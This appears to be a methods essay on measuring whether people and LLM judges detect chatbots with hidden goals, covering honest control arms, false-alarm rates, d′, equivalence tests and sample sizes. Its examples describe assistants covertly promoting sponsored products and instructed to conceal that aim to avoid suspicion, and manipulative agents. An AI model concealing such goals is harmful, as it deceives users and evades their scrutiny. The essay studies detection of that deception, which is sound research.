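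People seem less likely to suspect a chatbot that asks follow-up questions, at least in mental health, even though repeated questions about someone's life could be a way to collect data. Agreement that the chatbot "tried to get to know you" averaged 4.13 among people who thought it was caring and only 1.94 among those who reported manipulation. This result may not carry over to a shopping assistant, where the same questions might look like preparation for a sale.

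Unrequested brand names could plausibly raise suspicion in a study of hidden promotion, but people often miss them or don't see them as advertising. In Tang and colleagues' study, between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups whose chatbots inserted adverts noticed products or brands, and fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions", and another saw nothing odd in a mention of Marvel because it suited the story they were writing. An honest assistant may therefore cause few false alarms when it names a relevant brand, but could cause more when the brand is irrelevant.

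Tang and colleagues also had 57 people use a chatbot with no adverts, and asked all participants whether the chatbot was advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. A study of brand names needs both these questions and a group that uses an honest chatbot. Another version could tell the model to use real product names as examples, with no commercial purpose, to measure how often people mistake harmless mentions for promotion.

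Refusals may also cause suspicion. A model that declines to discuss a political candidate may look as if it is hiding an opinion, even when its developer has told it to avoid the whole subject. Correcting people carries a similar risk. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated the chatbot unreliable because it had identified a problem that the participant still didn't think was real. Honest assistants sometimes have to refuse requests and correct people, so a control that never does either would give a misleading baseline.

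### Telling the two sources apart

To measure blanket suspicion, researchers should ask people about motives before the conversation. The attitude scale in the mental health study includes an item on whether people would trust an AI with their life savings, but that measures general confidence. A more relevant item would be "Companies design chatbots to steer people towards whatever makes the company money." Asking this immediately before the chat could put people on guard, so researchers should ask it in a separate survey some days earlier.

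The baseline false-alarm rate depends on who takes part. Suppose half the participants in an honest-assistant arm distrust chatbot companies and have a false-alarm rate of 16%, while the other half don't and have a rate of 4%. The overall baseline is 10%. In a population where 80% of people are distrustful, the same assistant would have a baseline of about 13.6% (0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 4%). This adjustment works only if each group behaves similarly in both populations, but it is safer than assuming that 10% applies everywhere.

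A team can test whether quirks matter by randomly assigning people to several honest models. The groups will start with similar levels of distrust, so a clear difference in false alarms must come from the models. The interface should hide the models' names, because people may have opinions about particular developers. The team would need about 140 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 15%.

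A difference between models doesn't show which quirk caused it, since one model may flatter more, write longer replies and invent more facts. To investigate, the team can keep the model fixed and change one quirk at a time through the prompt. Sun and Wang's results suggest also testing combinations, because agreement made the assistant seem more authentic in a neutral tone but less authentic when combined with praise.

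The team must also check that participants notice the change. Sun and Wang's prompts differed sharply in tone, but participants rated the praising assistants 4.97 for how complimentary they seemed and the neutral ones 4.81. If a study with so small a difference found no effect of praise on suspicion, the reason might just be that participants didn't find one assistant more flattering than the other.

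Honest-arm participants can also explain their suspicions in their own words. Pataranutaporn and colleagues followed their question about motives by asking why the participant thought the chatbot had that motive. Coders could sort such answers by source, as with these invented examples:

| Answer | Code |
|---|---|
| "All these bots are there to sell you something." | Distrust of chatbots in general |
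| "It told me every question I asked was brilliant." | Flattery |
| "It recommended a fitness tracker when I'd asked about sleep." | Unrequested product |
| "It quoted a review that doesn't exist." | Invented fact |
| "There's always a catch in these studies." | Distrust of the research |

People don't always know why they became suspicious. Someone who arrived expecting a sales pitch may point to the assistant's flattery because it sounds like better evidence than a general dislike of chatbots. Coders should compare each explanation with the participant's earlier answers and the transcript. If people who complain about flattery received no more of it than anyone else, but were much more distrustful beforehand, flattery is probably not the main cause of their suspicion.

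Prior distrust and the assistant's quirks can also act together. Suppose that 40% of participants expect hidden adverts, that the honest assistant independently mentions a brand in 30% of conversations, and that people become suspicious only when both are true. The false-alarm rate is then 12%. Removing the brand names would reduce it to zero, and so would recruiting only people who don't expect adverts. The 12% therefore can't be split into a share caused by quirks and a share caused by distrust, so the team should report a separate false-alarm rate for each combination of attitude and quirk.

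## Comparing the covert and honest arms

Asking both arms the same question gives two rates to compare, the hit rate (h) and the false-alarm rate (f). The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues is large enough to illustrate the usual calculations. Its closest equivalent to an honest arm is the group whose chatbot listed sponsored books first but had no instructions to promote them. In that group, f was 10.7%. The hit rate was 22.3% when the chatbot promoted sponsored books and 14.6% when it also had instructions to avoid raising suspicion.

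### The difference between the rates

The simplest comparison is h − f, which before rounding is 11.7 percentage points for the persuasive chatbot and 4.0 for the concealed one. With random assignment, these figures estimate how many more people per hundred reported bias because of the promotion.

Both rates come from samples, so the standard error of the difference has a term for each arm:

SE = √[h(1 − h)/n + f(1 − f)/m]

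Here n and m are the numbers of people in the covert and honest arms. For the concealed chatbot, with 403 people in each arm, the standard error is about 2.3 points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives −0.6 to 8.6 points.

The baseline rate of 10.7% is an estimate, with an interval from 7.6% to 13.7%. It is easy to overlook this uncertainty and treat the baseline as exact. A reader who did so would conclude that the concealed chatbot raised suspicion, because the 95% interval for the concealed group's rate, 11.2% to 18.1%, excludes 10.7%. Anyone who compares a new covert arm with a published false-alarm rate as if that rate were exact makes the same mistake.

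The rate in the group that saw "Sponsored" labels was 29.3 points above the baseline. The increase was about 40% as large with unlabelled persuasion and about 14% as large with concealed persuasion.

### Correcting for guessing

The difference h − f leaves out people who noticed the promotion but would have reported bias anyway. To include them, suppose that a share d of the covert arm notices the hidden goal and always says so, while everyone else reports suspicion at the same rate as the honest arm. Then h = d + (1 − d)f, which rearranges to:

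d = (h − f)/(1 − f)

This gives (0.223 − 0.107)/0.893, or about 13%, for the persuasive chatbot (95% interval roughly 7% to 18%) and about 4% for the concealed one (roughly −1% to 9%). A detection rate can't be negative, so the lower end of the second interval only means that the data are compatible with no detection.

The formula is also used to score multiple-choice tests, where it removes the marks that students would get by luck. In stealth studies, it cancels out the effect of a leading question that prompts the same share of unsuspecting people in both arms to say yes. In the earlier invented example, such a question raised the rate from 30% to 44% in the covert arm and from 5% to 24% in the honest arm, but the corrected rate is 26.3% either way (0.25/0.95 and 0.20/0.76).

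The formula can fail badly if the people most prone to suspicion are also the best at spotting a hidden goal. Suppose 10% of people accuse every assistant of bias, and in the covert arm only these people read the recommendations closely enough to see which product the assistant is pushing. Both rates are then 10%, so the formula gives zero even though a tenth of the covert arm spotted the hidden goal.

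### Sensitivity and response bias

The correction for guessing assumes that people either notice the goal or don't. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, assumes instead that every conversation leaves a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. People report suspicion when the impression passes their own threshold. If the impressions in each arm follow a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between the two curves is:

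d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z (NORM.S.INV in most spreadsheets) converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50% and negative for lower proportions. For the persuasive chatbot, d′ is −0.76 − (−1.24), or about 0.48. For the concealed one, it is −1.05 − (−1.24), or about 0.19.

Each d′ can be converted to the probability that a random covert conversation left a more suspicious impression than a random honest one. Under the theory's assumptions, this probability is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. It is 63% for the persuasive chatbot and 55% for the concealed one, where 50% would mean that people could not tell the covert and honest arms apart.

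Sensitivity is separate from response bias, which is how readily people say yes. The usual measure of response bias is c = −½[z(h) + z(f)], and a high value means people need a strong impression before they report anything. The distinction matters in the invented seven-point ratings from earlier, where a strict cut-off of 6 gave hit and false-alarm rates of 22% and 6%, and a looser cut-off of 4 gave 60% and 34%. Relaxing the cut-off lowers c from 1.16 to 0.08 and raises the difference between the rates from 16 points to 26 and the corrected rate from 17% to 39%, but d′ falls only from 0.78 to 0.67. In the bookshop, c was about 1.0 for the persuasive chatbot, so participants were fairly reluctant to report bias.

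| Group | h | h − f | Corrected for guessing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 11.7 points | 13% | 0.48 |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 4.0 points | 4% | 0.19 |
| Persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 29.3 points | 33% | 0.99 |

If the bell-curve assumption is right, d′ should be about the same at every cut-off on a rating scale. This allows a rough check that a single yes/no question, with only one cut-off, can't provide. Thresholds also vary from person to person, and because each participant answers only once, this variation makes the two curves overlap more. The group's d′ therefore tends to understate how well a typical individual could tell the assistants apart.

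### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

Salvi and colleagues write that concealment brought reports of bias "back to levels statistically indistinguishable from the placement baselines". This is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the concealed chatbot raised no more suspicion than the baseline one.

The team's own interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 10.4 points. It is wider than the ordinary interval because the team compared five groups in ten pairs and widened every interval so that all ten would contain their true values at once 95% of the time. The interval includes both zero and 10, so the data are compatible with the concealed chatbot leaving suspicion unchanged or nearly doubling it.

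*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to find one. The bookshop experiment was small for comparing suspicion between groups, because the team had chosen about 400 people per group to detect a 10-point difference in how many picked a sponsored book. If concealment really raised suspicion by 4 points, the corrected test would have detected it only about 15% of the time.

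The same paper has a clearer case of treating a non-significant result as proof of equality. Salvi and colleagues predicted that the search page and the baseline chat would have equal detection scores, and they list the prediction as supported because the scores differed by 0.8 points (p = 0.95). A high p-value can't show that the scores are equal. The interval for the difference, from −2.2 to 3.7 points, is better evidence, but both scores are near 3%, so a difference of 3.7 points would mean that one was more than double the other.

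### Testing for equivalence

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that two groups differ by exactly zero, short of measuring everyone. An equivalence test can show that any difference is smaller than the smallest difference the researchers care about. In the article's example, patients with back pain rate their pain on a 100 mm line. They start to say they feel "slightly better" when the rating changes by about 9 mm, so researchers can treat smaller differences as unimportant.

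Suspicion has no such agreed threshold. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest and fixing it in advance. For a stealth claim, the margin should also be small compared with the expected baseline. If 5% of people suspect an honest assistant, then with a 10-point margin, a covert assistant that 14% suspect could count as equivalent.

The usual method for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out an excess of 5 points or more in the covert arm, and the other checks whether they rule out a shortfall that large. The arms count as equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for h − f lies entirely between −5 and 5.

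Without correction for the ten comparisons, the 90% interval for the concealed chatbot is 0.1 to 7.8 points. The upper end is above 5, so the result fails the equivalence test. The lower end is just above zero, so if this had been the team's only comparison, suspicion would have been significantly higher in the concealed arm on a one-sided test (p = 0.045). The evidence leans towards a small increase in suspicion.

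To plan an equivalence test with an 80% chance of success, a team can estimate the number of people needed in each arm as follows, where δ is the margin and h and f are the rates it expects:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [h(1 − h) + f(1 − f)]/(δ − |h − f|)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each test and the 1.282 from the 80% power. For rates of 75% and 80% and a margin of 20 percentage points, the formula gives 133 people per group, which matches the worked example in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator*.

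With both rates at 11% and a margin of 5 points, a study needs about 670 people per arm. The bookshop experiment had about 400, which would have given it a 47% chance of demonstrating equivalence even if the two chatbots had drawn identical levels of suspicion. The requirement depends heavily on both the margin and the baseline:

| Rate in both arms | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
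|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 330 | 80 |
| 11% | 1,860 | 670 | 170 |
| 30% | 4,000 | 1,440 | 360 |

These figures are people per arm and assume that the true rates are equal. A team that expects even a slight difference needs many more people. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary epidemiology institute, warns that the requirement rises steeply as the expected difference approaches the margin, and that this is where optimistic planning most often fails. If the honest rate is 11% and the covert rate is 13%, the formula gives about 2,000 people per arm. The formula overestimates the number needed when the expected rates differ, and calculating the power directly gives about 1,450. The R function in TOSTER's *TOST Power for Tests of Two Proportions* can do such calculations.

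Many stealth claims need only one of the two tests. If the claim is that people suspect the covert assistant no more often than an honest one, the team only has to rule out a higher suspicion rate for the covert assistant. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It needs about 480 people per arm if both rates are 11% and the margin is 5 points. A covert assistant that drew less suspicion than the honest one would correctly pass.

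### What identification accuracy adds

Bookshop participants who reported bias also picked out the books they thought the assistant had favoured. On average, 68.0% of the books each person picked out were sponsored in the concealed group, compared with 37.6% in the baseline chat.

Because random picks would be right 20% of the time, these figures make it possible to estimate how many of the reports came from people who had noticed the promotion. Suppose a share t of those who reported bias had noticed it and picked only sponsored books, while the rest picked at random. The average accuracy, a, is then t + 0.2(1 − t), so:

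t = (a − 0.2)/0.8

The algebra is the same as in the correction for guessing, but the chance level comes from the shop's design rather than from a comparison group. In the concealed arm, t is (0.680 − 0.2)/0.8, or 60%. Since 14.6% of that arm reported bias, about 9% of it (0.60 × 14.6%) had really detected the promotion.

| | Baseline chat | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported bias | 10.7% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
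| Accuracy of their picks | 37.6% | 80.1% | 68.0% |
| Share of reports from real detectors | 22% | 75% | 60% |
| Real detectors, as a share of the arm | 2% | 17% | 9% |
| Other people reporting bias, as a share of the arm | 8% | 6% | 6% |

On this estimate, real detection was nearly four times as common with the concealed chatbot as with the baseline one. The yes/no question obscured this difference, partly because the other reports were less common with the concealed chatbot, which offset some of the extra detections.

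The 9% estimate is about double the 4% from the correction for guessing. About half of the gap arises because the correction counted every report in the baseline chat as a false alarm. Excluding the estimated real detectors from that chat gives a false-alarm rate of about 8.5% and raises the corrected rate for the concealed chatbot to nearly 7%. The rest of the gap could be chance, or it could mean that some of the people who spotted the promotion would have accused any chatbot, in which case the correction fails.

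The estimate also depends on the few people who reported bias, 59 in the concealed arm and 43 in the baseline chat. Sampling error in their accuracy alone gives a range for real detection of about 6% to 11% in the concealed arm and 0.4% to 4% in the baseline chat.

It also assumes that people who really noticed the promotion never pick a wrong book. Someone who noticed it but ticked two sponsored books and one ordinary one would score only 67%. If these people's picks were right 90% of the time on average, the estimate for the concealed arm would rise to about 10%.

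The assumption that everyone else picks at random is more doubtful. The concealed chatbot had instructions to keep its descriptions similar in length, but it wrote an average of 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others. Someone who distrusts all chatbots might say yes to the question about bias, then choose the book with the longest write-up. That person would often pick a sponsored book without having noticed anything during the chat.

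Suppose nobody in the baseline chat had noticed anything, and its 37.6% accuracy arose only because people tended to pick the first book on display. If suspicious people in the concealed arm had the same habit, the chance level would be 37.6% instead of 20%, and the estimate of real detection would fall from 9% to about 7%. With a chance level of 50%, it would be about 5%. Some people therefore still seem to have noticed the concealed promotion, though perhaps fewer than the simple calculation suggests.

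These figures omit people who noticed the promotion but answered no to the question about bias, because the questionnaire asked only those who said yes to pick books. A future study could ask everyone which product the assistant seemed to favour. If people who answered no also picked sponsored products more than 20% of the time, some may have noticed the promotion without thinking of it as bias. Others may just have picked the most prominent product, so the problem with the chance level would remain.

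### When nobody reports suspicion

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, none of the 40 people who discussed financial scenarios with the neutral assistant mentioned a hidden motive. The standard-error formula is unreliable here because f(1 − f)/m is zero when f is zero, which would mean the baseline was known exactly.

A simple alternative is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of n people has had an event and n is over 30, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no events in n people is (1 − p)ⁿ when the true rate is p. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

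For the neutral assistant, the limit is 3/40, or 7.5%. The exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/40), gives 7.2%. A statistics page from the University of York uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 to match the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which raises the limit to 8.8%. To show a baseline below 1%, a team would need about 300 people in the honest arm, none of whom reported suspicion.

An interval for the difference between the covert and honest arms is better than subtracting one arm's rate from the other's limit. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts, gives a range of about 2 to 27 percentage points for the simpler manipulative assistant and 14 to 45 points for the one with a list of psychological tactics. Both ranges exclude zero, but the first only narrowly. Subtracting the honest arm's 7.5% upper limit from the simpler manipulative assistant's 13.2% hit rate does not show that at least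 5.7% of people had detected something, because it pairs a pessimistic limit for one arm with a best estimate for the other. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons like this can mix methods and produce incoherent results.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate when the false-alarm rate is zero, because z(0) is minus infinity, which makes d′ infinite. A common fix is to add half a report to each count and one person to each total, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 for the simpler assistant and 1.7 for the one with tactics. If the true baseline were 7.5% and the hit rates were as observed, the values would be 0.3 and 0.9. A team with a zero count should report the range for each assistant rather than a single figure.

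Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was beforehand. Priors meant to add no information can give different estimates when the count is zero. For the neutral assistant, a prior that treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of 2.4%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using available outside information, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

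The closest outside information comes from the same experiment's emotional scenarios, where one of the 39 people who used the neutral assistant mentioned signs of influence. Using that result at full weight as a prior lowers the upper 95% limit on the false-alarm rate in the financial scenarios to about 4%. This is reasonable only if people volunteer suspicions about a fitness tracker as readily as about advice on a friendship, so a cautious team would give the emotional scenarios less weight.

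## How a baseline can hide or exaggerate covert behaviour

Even with an honest arm and correct arithmetic, a study can give a false impression of how well an assistant hid its goal. For example, a very high baseline can make a real difference look trivial, and a badly chosen honest assistant can make a clumsy covert one look stealthy. Readers can find signs of most of these errors in the published report.

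### The same ability at different baselines

Suppose three teams test the same two assistants, one with a covert goal and one honest, on similar participants. The first team words its question so cautiously that few participants say yes. The second asks a neutral question, and the third asks such a leading question that nearly everyone says yes.

| Question | Honest arm | Covert arm | Gap | Corrected for guessing | d′ |
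|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 16% | 0.80 |
| Neutral | 40% | 71% | 31 points | 52% | 0.81 |
| Leading | 90% | 98% | 8 points | 80% | 0.77 |

The measure of sensitivity, d′, is close to 0.8 in all three studies, so participants were about equally good at telling the assistants apart. The studies differed only in how readily participants reported suspicion. But the third team could truthfully write that the hidden goal raised suspicion by just 8 points, and a journalist could wrongly conclude that its covert assistant was much harder to spot than the second team's.

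Significance tests don't solve this problem. With 60 people per arm, the first two gaps would be statistically significant and the third would not. With 800 per arm, the third gap would be significant, but it would also pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

The correction for guessing has the opposite weakness. It implies that 80% of the third team's participants detected the hidden goal, compared with 16% of the first team's. If the bell-curve model behind d′ is right, that increase comes from the leading question, not better detection.

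Very low baselines also shrink the gap. With the same ability and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate would be only about 6%. A rate near 0% or 100% in either arm is therefore a warning sign. Authors can guard against this by reporting d′ alongside the gap.

### A baseline from an unsuitable assistant

In the invented example below, 30% of people always suspect the covert assistant, and only the honest arm changes.

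| Honest assistant | False-alarm rate | Gap | Sign in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 12% | 18 points | Prompts and reply lengths are similar in both arms |
| Full of quirks | 25% | 5 points | Honest-arm participants complain of flattery or invented facts |
| Unusually bland | 4% | 26 points | Honest replies are short and recommend little |
| Steers people itself | 20% | 10 points | Honest-arm participants favour one option more than they should |

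If the honest assistant has quirks that make people suspicious, the covert assistant looks stealthier by comparison. This can happen even when both arms use the same model, because covert prompts often contain rules about tone that suppress the model's usual flattery, while the honest arm keeps the model's default tone. Researchers could then report that people suspected the covert assistant barely more than an ordinary one. That would be true of the honest assistant they used, even if a better-matched one would have shown a gap of 18 points. The best evidence of this problem is the reasons honest-arm participants gave for their suspicion, so a report that omits those reasons is hard to check.

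A bland honest assistant makes the covert one look easier to detect. People find little to object to in the bland assistant, so the gap between the false-alarm rate and the detection rate reflects their dislike of ordinary recommendations as well as their reaction to the hidden goal. The bookshop baseline may have this problem, since its chatbot wrote no descriptions of the books it displayed.

The bookshop baseline also steered people a little by listing sponsored books first, so counting every report of bias there as a false alarm subtracts too much from the concealed chatbot's rate. Excluding the people estimated to have detected the real steering lowers the baseline to about 8.5% and raises the concealed chatbot's excess over it from 4 points to about 6.

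Salvi and colleagues checked the baseline chat for slanted language and found almost no difference between its descriptions of sponsored and other books. But that chat displayed the catalogue's own descriptions, and the software picked the sponsored books at random, so the check was very unlikely to find anything. Auditing an assistant's words can also miss steering through the order in which it shows items. The choices people made in the honest arm are a better guide, and they picked sponsored books somewhat more often than chance would predict.

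### Missing baselines and misread scores

Without a baseline, a covert assistant can seem easier to detect than it was. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the bookshop experiment as showing that "fewer than one in four participants noticed that they were being steered". This refers to the 22.3% who reported bias, but about half as many people reported bias in the baseline chatbot.

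Low figures can mislead in the other direction. Salvi and colleagues write that fewer than one in ten participants could identify the concealed promotion, based on a detection score of 9.5%. But that score is an average that gives partial credit, not a count of people. The share of people who correctly named at least one sponsored book must be at least 9.5% and at most 14.6%, which is the share who reported any bias. A "detection rate" can count people, correct picks or a mixture of the two, so it is worth checking which one a study reports.

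### Warnings that make people suspect everything

Several teams have tried to help people notice manipulation by warning them, labelling the assistant or teaching them how language models work. If more people then suspect a covert assistant, the help may have made them better at recognising manipulation, or it may have made them more suspicious of assistants in general.

Suppose that, without a warning, 10% of people suspect an honest assistant and 25% suspect a covert one. With a warning, 50% suspect the covert one. What this means depends on how many warned people suspect the honest assistant:

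| Warned people who suspect the honest assistant | Gap | d′ | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 1.28 | Much better judgement |
| 27% | 23 points | 0.61 | More suspicion, same judgement |
| 45% | 5 points | 0.13 | More suspicion, worse judgement |

Without a warning, the gap was 15 points and d′ was 0.61. In the middle row, the gap grows to 23 points, although people are no better at telling the assistants apart. Comparing gaps can therefore mislead even when the study has every group it needs. If a study has no warned honest arm, its results can't distinguish between the three rows.

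In the bookshop experiment, reports of bias rose from 22.3% to 39.9% when the team warned people and labelled the sponsored books. By the method used earlier to separate real detectors from people picking at random, real detection doubled from about 17% of participants to 34%, while other reports stayed at about 6%. The increase may reflect better judgement, but people who had grown suspicious of everything could also have named the right books just by reading the labels. An honest chatbot with the same general warning and no labels would have shown how much suspicion the warning caused by itself, but the experiment lacked that arm.

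#### Annotations on a manipulative agent

Smith and colleagues called their warning interface DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM shows users a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then places tags under replies that use emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users can open a tagged reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it may serve.

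People who saw these annotations rated the agent's advice as more biased (5.55 versus 4.30 out of 7) and trusted its good intentions less (3.51 versus 5.02) than people who didn't. Their suspicion was justified, since both groups had the same manipulative agent. But a notice that a chatbot could be manipulative might lower an honest assistant's ratings just as much, and the experiment had no honest assistant to test this.

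One result suggests that the distrust spread to AI assistants in general. Participants rated whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, first at the start and again after learning the agent's hidden incentive. Agreement fell further in the annotated group (d = −0.32, p = 0.002). General trust in AI fell in both groups, which Smith and colleagues attribute to meeting a manipulative agent. But the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation by then, and this alone could have lowered trust.

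The team also read all 1,927 messages from the annotated group. In 4.6% of them, participants challenged the agent's motives, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. This is a useful measure of suspicion because it doesn't require a questionnaire, but it needs a baseline, and the team coded no messages from the group without annotations.

In the experiment, the tags came from the agent's plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real product would have to infer the tactic from the text, and would sometimes tag innocent replies. A fairer test would run the same interface on an honest assistant and include some false tags.

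#### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a label, modelled on the transparency rules the European Union began applying in August 2026, stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

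The label alone had almost no effect, and an equivalence test showed that it changed people's ratings of how manipulative the conversation was by less than 0.4 points in either direction on a seven-point scale. Seeing the instructions raised that rating by 0.62 points compared with the label alone. It also about halved the chatbot's effect on people's attitudes, from a shift of 13.1 points to 6.3.

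All three groups used the same persuasive chatbot, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate for manipulation. The third group's higher ratings show that people understood a true disclosure. To test whether disclosure also improves their judgement, the team could give an honest chatbot a card in the same format, quoting its harmless instructions. If ratings of manipulation also rose for the honest chatbot, the format would be making people wary.

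The label result also doesn't prove that labels are harmless to honest assistants. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Because the researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, even the group with no disclosure had some reason to expect persuasion.

The study does contain one real false-alarm rate, but for a different question, whether people remembered seeing an AI label. Of the people shown no label, 29.5% remembered one, compared with 97.8% of those shown only the label. That difference is large, but if a less prominent label had produced a figure of 35%, a report without the comparison group might have claimed that a third of people noticed it.

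#### Teaching people how language models work

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose between responses, and they see how a model can learn to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then met one of three persuasive agents, which asked for a donation to a children's charity, begged for money without naming a cause, or recommended hotels.

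The tutorial cut the odds that an agent would succeed by 42%. Success rates fell for all three agents, including the charity one, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. No agent was neutral, so the experiment can't show how trained people would treat an assistant that wasn't trying to persuade them.

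Fan and colleagues do see signs that some discernment remained. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $71.81 versus $62.45) and less to the agent that begged ($43.18 versus $60.82). But these comparisons include only people who agreed to pay, and the tutorial affected who agreed, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable. The payments were also imaginary.

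The other sign is that trained people rated the hotel agent as more truthful (6.17 versus 5.31 out of 7). Fan and colleagues class this agent as ethical, but they designed it to favour certain "Featured" hotels. They counted biased information in 23.2% of its sentences and scarcity in 15%, both higher shares than for the agent that begged for money. The higher rating could just as well mean that the tutorial made people trust an assistant more even though it was steering them.

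The comparison video may also have made people warier. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both lessons covered the limitations of AI. A third group with no lesson would have shown people's ordinary level of suspicion.

#### Honest and manipulative messages in one conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues mixed honest and manipulative messages in the same conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with an assistant that sent 28 messages, 10 of them scripted to be manipulative. Participants could flag any message. Some groups read about manipulative tactics beforehand, and others had an animated dog that barked when a classifier detected manipulation.

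Under this design, a flag on one of the 18 neutral messages is a false alarm, so the conversation supplies a partial baseline. It can't fully replace an honest arm, because suspicion of one message may carry over to the next. The design does allow a check that the neutral messages were neutral. Two of the researchers judged a sample without knowing which messages were which, and each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 scripted messages and only 2 of the 99 neutral ones.

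Participants were far less observant. Four in five flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the warnings made little difference. But a warning that needed no reply reduced how often people accepted the manipulative suggestions, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Comparing how often they accepted ordinary suggestions would show whether the warning made them more discerning or just less willing to accept any suggestion.

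#### Evidence from misinformation research

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which showing people the tactics of misinformation improved their judgement without making them generally distrustful. Those experiments mostly used static material such as posts and headlines, so the result may not apply to a conversation in which helpful and manipulative replies alternate.

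Language models given similar warnings show more of the worrying pattern, in which response bias shifts more than discrimination. *Beyond Belief* (2026) measured the two separately in models exposed to misinformation and found this pattern for most interventions. On one Llama model, three interventions moved the criterion c, which measures response bias, by 0.28 to 0.33, but changed discrimination by less than 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There were exceptions, such as a plain instruction to be sceptical, which improved discrimination by 0.094 on another model. These results may not carry over to people, but studies of human users could use the same analysis.

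### What one person's suspicion is worth

Half of the assistants in an experiment may have hidden goals. The proportion is probably much smaller in ordinary use, so a report of suspicion there would be more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose 1% of deployed assistants have a hidden goal, and users suspect 22.3% of those and 10.7% of the rest, the same rates as in the bookshop. Out of 10,000 users, 100 have an assistant with a hidden goal, and about 22 of them become suspicious. The other 9,900 have an honest assistant, and about 1,059 of them become suspicious. So 22 of the 1,081 suspicions, or about 2%, are correct. If half of the assistants had hidden goals, about 68% of suspicions would be correct.

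If a user becomes suspicious, the chance that their assistant has a hidden goal therefore roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. If they don't, it falls only to about 0.9%. At this hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2% for half of all suspicions to be correct, which is far below anything a yes/no question has produced.

The suspicion rate across many users is more informative. If 22% of 400 users suspected a deployed assistant, and an honest version of the same assistant would draw suspicion from 11%, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But outsiders rarely have an honest version to test, so they would have to use a baseline from another product, and a difference of that size could then easily come from flattery or a recent news story.

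### The same problem for automated judges

The difficulty remains when software replaces users. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had language models write replies with ten kinds of hidden intention, including commercial promotion, political slant and false claims of authority. They asked other language models to judge which replies contained one. Half of the test cases had no hidden intention and served as the honest controls.

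The table shows the average results for three judges that did not know which kind of manipulation to look for. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | Correct share of flags if 1% of replies are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3% | 48% | 1.8 | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 80% | 1.7 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 98% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

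Judging only by averages over ten kinds of manipulation, o3 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally good at telling manipulative replies from clean ones, since their d′ values are nearly the same. They differed mainly in how readily they flagged replies. One missed half of the manipulation and the other flagged two-thirds of innocent replies, which Srivastav and colleagues describe as opposite weaknesses.

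All three did much better than the bookshop's customers, whose d′ was 0.48, but they had an easier task because the hidden intention was openly expressed in each reply. Most of their flags would still be wrong if manipulation were rare. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that audits need extremely low false-alarm rates to be practical. A newer model, GPT-5.4, didn't solve the problem. It raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 (10%) but missed more of the manipulation (27%, compared with 20%).

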